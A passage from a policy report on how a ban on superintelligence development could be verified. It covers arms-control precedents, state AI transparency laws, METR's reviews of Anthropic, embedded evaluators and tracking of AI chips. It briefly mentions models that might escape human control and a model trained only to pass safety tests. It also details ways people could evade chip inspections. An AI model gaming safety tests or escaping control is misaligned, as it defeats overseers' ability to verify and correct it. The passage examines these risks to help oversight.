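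This explains a good deal, but not the Soviet biological programme. A weapon that one government considers nearly useless may look valuable to another, especially if nobody will check. Low military value also fits the first condition, because a modest chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the gain is small. Worryingly, these treaties therefore provide little evidence about how inspections would perform when the gain is very large.

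Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They add that IAEA-style monitoring has applied largely to regional powers and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. The last claim is slightly too strong, since Soviet inspectors spent years outside a missile plant in Utah. But they checked what came out of the plant and had no general right to examine the research inside.

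Better relations may also have come before inspections. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections for decades, until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them as part of a broader attempt to end the Cold War. When relations between the United States and Russia worsened again, the missile treaties collapsed. On this view, inspections work mainly between governments that already want to cooperate.

Many of the same countries joined the biological and chemical weapons treaties, so comparing the two offers some evidence that inspections matter in their own right. The Soviet Union ran an industrial-scale weapons programme for most of two decades under the biological treaty, which has no inspections. No violation on that scale has come to light in a country under routine chemical inspections. The comparison is only suggestive, because biological work is easier to hide and the Soviet Union had collapsed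 before chemical inspections began. The record supports the fairly narrow conclusion that inspections make large violations at declared sites difficult, while violations elsewhere usually come to light through defectors, intelligence or the use of the weapon.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology is not deeply embedded in the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence would meet both, because a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI and nobody depends on its products yet. This is true of the finished system but less true of the project, because developers train frontier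 models on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings, that run permitted chatbots. An inspector would need to know which calculations a chip has performed, which is harder than X-raying a container, as missile inspectors could.

AI also differs in how much money is at stake. Scher compares it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals that countries agreed to phase out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was then worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth about $4 trillion in 2025. Market size and share value are different measures, so the ratio means little, but the gap is plainly enormous. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Scher also observes that private companies build most AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, and that people have not come to see AI as inherently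 dangerous the way they see nerve gas.

The most serious difference between a ban on AI development and the ban on biological weapons may be how soon a violation must be discovered. The world found out about the Soviet biological programme very late, and survived because no one used the weapons in a war. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, discovering a violation even one year late, let alone 17, could be useless. A forbidden training run may take only days, and the resulting model is much harder to destroy than a missile because it is a file that can be copied. By the time inspectors reached the data centre, copies could exist at undeclared sites.

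## How much can transparency rules prove?

Transparency rules are the cheapest way to find out what AI developers are doing. They require a company to disclose facts about its own models, tests and accidents. Verification goes further by letting someone else establish those facts independently. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Several American states already have transparency laws for frontier AI, and a national ban could build on them.

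### What disclosure adds to a ban

An inspector cannot tell that chips have gone missing without knowing how many there were to begin with. Declarations of chips, data centres and training runs would supply that baseline, much as members' stockpile declarations did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Regular reports can also warn governments that superintelligence may be closer than they thought, for example if a company reports that its models now do much of its research. Prosecutors may also be able to prove that a signed declaration was false, which is usually easier than proving that someone intended to build a superintelligence.

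Declarations are most useful when someone else holds records of the same thing. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the sellers' records show that it bought 110,000. The missing 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in a little over two days. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar cross-check for training runs. A developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would confirm the notice before granting access. This works less well for a developer such as Google that owns its data centres.

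Disclosure cannot show that a forbidden project does not exist. One undeclared data centre proves a declaration false, but no number of accurate entries proves it complete. An honest company and a careful cheat would file the same report, so a clean report should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that a company is violating a ban, and expects every honest company and 95% of violators to file a clean report. After receiving one, it should put the chance of a violation at

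(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%

If an independent check found nothing, the figure would fall to about 5% if the check exposes half of all violators, or about 1% if it exposes nine in ten.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that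 office within 15 days of discovering them.

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check these documents before publication. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

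New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and assess the companies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

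Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar disclosure rules and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the audit requirement in July 2026 as a first among state laws. An auditor can compare a company's published framework with its internal records, which the public cannot do. In September, California passed a law on audit standards, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

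These laws are weak tools for enforcing a ban. A company whose largest training run was 10^25 FLOP would be ten times over MIRI's limit but have no obligations under SB 53. The fines are also small. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. A fine that size would hardly deter someone who expected to gain a great deal from superintelligence.

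Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company supported all three laws so that the public could see risks as they emerged and legislators could later write more precise rules. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation. He wants outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for its ability to assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research. He also wants the government to be able to block the release of any model that fails.

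The laws' sponsors also want more than disclosure. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, by Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing, with terms that third parties could verify independently. The sponsors presented this as a response to how slowly governments act, not as a substitute for government action.

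### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reports that it commits them to internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but the one-page document lists no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

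The White House added dates on 3 December, when it said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the audits but wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Their objection is especially strong in the case of a ban, which is meant to stop a system that might leave no courts to enforce those laws.

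### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of how disclosure works under pressure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. During 2026 it repeatedly checked Anthropic's public statements about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. These checks are directly relevant to a ban because AI systems that build better AI systems are among the things campaigners most want to stop.

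In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

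The next report, in August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

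Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it conveyed only the more reassuring part of what the company believed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

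METR published its estimate on the same day as the review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models.

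METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The range was this wide even though Anthropic cooperated and gave outsiders access for most of a quarter. If a pacing agreement had limited companies to 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying.

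Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

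Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the details that would let an outsider check how fast a laboratory is improving are often the ones that would help a competitor catch up. But everyone else, including a rival government, then has to trust METR's judgement. Enforcing a limit on the size of training runs would require less sensitive information than estimating research speed, but it would still require some. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about compute as an example of what the company cannot share publicly. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would therefore have to receive, in confidence, figures that companies now keep secret.

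### The withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Transparency could not prevent this, but because Anthropic had published the pledge, anyone could compare the old policy with the new one.

SB 53 would not have prevented it either. The law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, but the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore promise not to train a certain kind of model, change its mind and still comply with the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgement.

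### Evaluators inside the companies

Many people who build frontier AI want better evidence than company reports can provide. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 asked for the technical and governance tools to slow automated AI research if that became necessary, but not for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta AI's chief scientist) among the signatories. Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September.

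The signatories' comments on the statement's website show less agreement than one might assume from their numbers. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a plan better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, preferred that laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

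In September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He conceded that Anthropic's own reports, though hundreds of pages long, had an obvious limitation because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

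Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its competitors, and in October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Amodei compares the arrangement to a regulator placing supervisors inside a bank. The comparison makes the current arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for the state and has the legal power to demand documents, while METR has only a voluntary agreement with the company it is evaluating.

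Embedded evaluators could learn much that published reports leave out. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect them to have access to a company's models, logs, processes and communications. A training run on thousands of chips leaves traces in all of these, and a company would struggle to hide one from a competent evaluator who could read the scheduling records and talk to the engineers. Evaluators can also see models long before the public does. METR's assessment used the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which can show that a system is already helping to build its successor.

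Transparency rules would not reveal whatever a company kept from its ordinary employees. A laboratory that wanted to hide a project could restrict it to a small group with separate accounts and leave its chips out of the usual logs, and only someone checking the data centre would notice. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. That limitation was reasonable for a voluntary exercise, but a ban has to work against such developers.

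Evaluators would also see nothing at a company that did not admit them, or in a military laboratory or a foreign country. Leicht notes that if a single major developer refuses to join an agreement on pacing, almost as much risk remains as without the agreement. Amodei included embedded evaluators among the five principles for legislation that he proposed in November. A law could require every frontier developer in the United States to admit them, but Congress could not place them in Chinese companies.

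Another objection is that evaluators would not know what to look for. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly prove true or false. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on a safety test may only show that the developer trained the model to pass it. This is a serious problem for rules that require a model to be safe and for bans that depend on what a system can do, but much less so for a compute limit. An evaluator who did not understand the model could still use accurate logs to determine whether any training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

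Wider access also creates new targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator embedded in several companies would be an even more attractive target because it would hold confidential information about all of them.

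### Employees as a source of evidence

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how quickly talking can become difficult. By early October 2026, the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

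The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what the company had authorised. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more cautious about answering an evaluator's questions.

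Legal protection for whistleblowers is meant to reduce that caution. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists it as one of four ways to verify what a developer is doing, alongside audits and checks built into software and hardware. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

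These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and the technicians who run data centres. They apply only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A researcher who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR therefore cannot count on this part of the law.

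A ban on very large training runs would strengthen the position of potential whistleblowers, because an engineer who saw such a run would have evidence of an offence. At present, that engineer has usually seen nothing illegal. California's general employment law already protects workers who report violations of state or federal law to the authorities. The ban could also offer rewards, as American securities law does for people who report fraud, to compensate employees who risk losing valuable shares and a career in a small industry.

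Many employees may still prefer to stay anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the employees' statement saved on the day of its release, shows 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 withheld their names, although the statement accused nobody of wrongdoing and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it.

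## Why is the chip supply chain proposed as the place to enforce a ban?

Company reports and whistleblowers reveal only what people inside a company are willing to disclose. AI chips can also be traced through records outside the company, kept by the factories that make them and the firms that ship them. Most of the detailed plans for an international agreement would use those records. Of the eight plans compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include a register of where chips are, and six would track chips as they are produced.

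### Chips compared with other points of control

A government could try to enforce a ban by controlling data, algorithms, researchers or trained models instead of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for choosing chips. It compares the options by how easily outsiders can detect, withhold and measure each one, and by how few suppliers control it.

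| | Easy to see | Easy to withhold | Easy to count | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Researchers | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The chips for a frontier training run usually sit in a large building with heavy cooling and its own power supply. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres in the largest class, above 100 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

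Data and algorithms are much harder to contain than chips, because once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them almost for free. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Researchers are easier to observe, but nobody has a good measure of how much a particular person could contribute, and civil liberties rightly limit a government's control over where people work. A finished model is a poor target because each copy needs relatively few chips to run, and a thief can make more copies.

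The ratings are judgements that mainly compare the inputs with one another. Sastry and colleagues accept that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing.

Chip design has become less concentrated since 2024. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, above 90%, but Google and Amazon now do much of their AI work on chips they designed themselves. This makes little difference to counting chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures these chips as well as Nvidia's. The number of chips already in use is a bigger problem, because controls on new chips don't affect them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, some of which outsiders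 cannot trace to an owner. Developers have also become better at spreading a training run over several sites, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips they need, so a violator may not need a conspicuously large data centre.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Making AI chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML knows who bought each one, and the Dutch government has never licensed a sale to China. ASML could also gradually halt existing machines by withholding parts and maintenance.

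Developing a replacement for existing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would take years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. Older lithography machines can make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more of the chips.

TSMC uses ASML's machines to make almost all of the world's most advanced processors, following its customers' designs. It knows how many wafers it has started and how many usable processors they yielded, so its factories are probably the best single place to count processors. TSMC can refuse a customer, and both Taiwan and the United States can press it to do so. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but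 moving a chip to another manufacturer means redesigning much of it.

Even an accurate count of the chips TSMC makes would not always show who ends up with them, because TSMC itself does not always know. In 2024, analysts took apart a processor from the Chinese company Huawei, which was under American sanctions, and found silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC traced it to an order from another Chinese firm, Sophgo, and stopped supplying that firm. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials as saying that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC.

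A processor is of little use for frontier AI until it is mounted beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make this memory in quantity. TSMC does most of the mounting, using a process called CoWoS packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative with a comparable scale and success rate.

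Inspectors can check these companies' records against one another. Suppose a chip needs eight memory stacks, and the memory makers ship 8.8 million stacks for it in a year, enough for 1.1 million chips. If TSMC reports that it packaged one million, inspectors have to account for the other 800,000 stacks. Some may be faulty or in storage, but some might have gone to an undeclared packaging line.

The company that designed the chip, such as Nvidia, decides who may buy it. The designer can store a unique secret key in each chip, and it writes software that most customers rely on. Firms such as Foxconn, Dell and Super Micro then build the chips into servers and sell them to cloud companies, governments and resellers. These firms can record serial numbers and delivery addresses, but if one refuses an order, another can usually fill it. The data-centre owner is the last to handle the chip and decides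 who can rent it. A government that wants to stop production therefore has the most power over the first few companies in the chain, but data-centre owners have the best information about who uses a chip.

The companies hardest to replace are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States and China could not run such a system alone. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because China claims the island as its territory. The IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites in Taiwan are a partial precedent, since Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

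Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new AI chips through today's supply chain, and could halt production if tracking failed. They assess only whether this is technically possible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes that stopping TSMC's AI chip production would provoke.

### A register of chips

A chip registry is a database of every AI chip above a certain performance level, updated whenever a chip changes hands or moves. In the international version that Sastry and colleagues discuss, manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and a unique identifier on each chip would let an inspector match it to its entry.

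Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. They think monitoring data centres would still help but expect it to be less reliable. A government may be able to hide a data centre, and distributed training could let many small sites act as one large one. Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and only a few factories make the advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart would first locate each chip, either through declarations and visits or at the factory, and then make sure that it cannot be moved unnoticed. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in.

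Inspectors would not have to test every chip to check the register. Suppose an owner has secretly replaced a fraction *f* of the chips in a data centre with dummies. If inspectors test *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one dummy is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 tests give inspectors a 95% chance of discovering it. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which is more than the roughly 770 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, within a month. Inspectors would need about 3,000 tests to have the same chance of noticing that 100 chips are missing.

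Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If the owners of 20 million chips wrote off 1% of them each year, 200,000 would leave the register. If 1% of those write-offs were false, 2,000 working chips would be off the register. If each was as fast as an H100, together they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The rules would therefore have to make owners hand over broken chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

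### Smuggling under export controls

The closest real-world test of chip controls is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, because nobody can observe the whole trade.

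A ban on MIRI's terms could not tolerate a leak of that size, whereas an export control can if it still slows the rival down. If the smuggled chips were comparable to H100s, 140,000 of them would be about 180 times as many as needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, and even 10,000 would be 13 times as many.

Prosecutors have brought several large cases. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips at 2025 prices, a small fraction of the estimated trade.

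In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the group had set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors after the real ones were gone. Testing a random sample of the chips, rather than just counting servers, would have exposed the trick.

The case with the greatest political effect concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia did not put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). A federal indictment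 now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to the Megaspeed executive.

Sales ended at least five months after that investigation began. That delay is not unusual for a criminal inquiry, but it would be far too slow for a ban that a violator could break in days.

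### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies, using chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, explains that sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was located. But the controls did not cover a Chinese company that used someone else's chips over the internet. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole, which the US government moved to close in November.

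Renting chips remotely would be a smaller problem for a ban than for export controls. American officials want to keep computing power from Chinese companies in particular, so they need to know who each customer is. A ban would forbid certain training runs no matter who orders them. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, inspectors could still visit the building that holds them, and whether Malaysia has joined the agreement matters more than where the customer comes from.

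### American policy in December 2026

American policy on selling chips to China changed direction twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). This made sales of the Nvidia H200 possible, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remained off limits. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

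In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler also pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, but on 17 November Nvidia announced it was no longer shipping the chips to China.

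Nvidia gave no reason for stopping its shipments of US-approved AI chips to China, but the Chinese government had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that China also required its companies to keep most of the chips they could buy under American licenses outside the mainland.

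The United States tightened its chip export controls on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes the new rule, which restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Operators have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Sellers also need new licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the licences, according to Johnson. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two presidents made no breakthrough on chip controls at their meeting.

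Congress is likely to go further. The Business Times reported on 9 December that lawmakers were on track to pass three export control measures within days as part of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking exported chips, and the Match Act is meant to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan adopt American limits on selling equipment to Chinese chipmakers.

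### Chips made in China

Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them without EUV machines. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. Kessler's figure is a rival government's estimate and Bloomberg's is a production target, so neither measures how many chips reached customers. By August 2026, according to James, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market.

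These numbers are small compared with Nvidia's sales but very large compared with the limits in MIRI's draft. If a Huawei chip is half as fast as an H100, 200,000 of them have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, about 130 times what a developer would need to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. ASML could slow production by refusing to maintain the older machines it sold to SMIC, but neither ASML nor TSMC can count the chips SMIC makes. To count them, inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories, with the Chinese government's consent.

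### Checking a chip's location remotely

Inspectors could also ask a chip where it is. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its response, which the chip signs with its secret key. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × response time in milliseconds

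A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow response proves much less, since ordinary network delays can also cause one.

This method can establish a chip's general location without giving inspectors access to the building. Its main weakness is that smugglers could extract the chip's key, leave a small device in Malaysia to respond in the chip's place, and use the chip in China. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on such checks. A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or stolen, and someone would still have to check in person to find out which.

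Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional location software by December 2025. As introduced in the Senate earlier that year, the Chip Security Act would have made location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Chinese officials have been suspicious of such features. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Under a treaty, Chinese officials would probably be just as suspicious of a location check that only American companies could read, so both sides would need to be able to examine the design and see the results.

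### Denying chips to a rival or controlling them together

US export controls are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because the buyer's government has no wish to enforce them. Chinese customs officers have little reason to stop a shipment of smuggled Nvidia chips. If China joined a ban, a private company with unregistered chips would have to hide them from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors, which would make smuggling on the scale of 2024 much harder. But if the Chinese government itself decided to cheat, this advantage would disappear, and its customs service could help bring chips in.

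Export controls also affect how well a later ban would work. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which reduces the number of chips that ASML, TSMC and the memory makers can account for. But Scher and Thiergart argue that the controls keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, so inspectors need the cooperation of fewer governments. The longer an agreement takes, the more likely China's own production is to outweigh that benefit.

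The controls have also been subject to diplomacy and lobbying. The January relaxation followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. In November, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, ABC News reported. If one government could loosen a ban's rules whenever it wanted a trade deal, other governments would have little reason to rely on those rules. This is an argument for giving the register to an international body, or at least for letting each party keep its own copy.

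### Legal and distributional objections

Any system that tracks chips gives officials information about private companies. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) asks who would do the checking, how they would keep the results secure, and whether companies would have to reveal trade secrets. It cites the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel Apple to help. A law that required companies to install monitoring software on their chips could revive that dispute.

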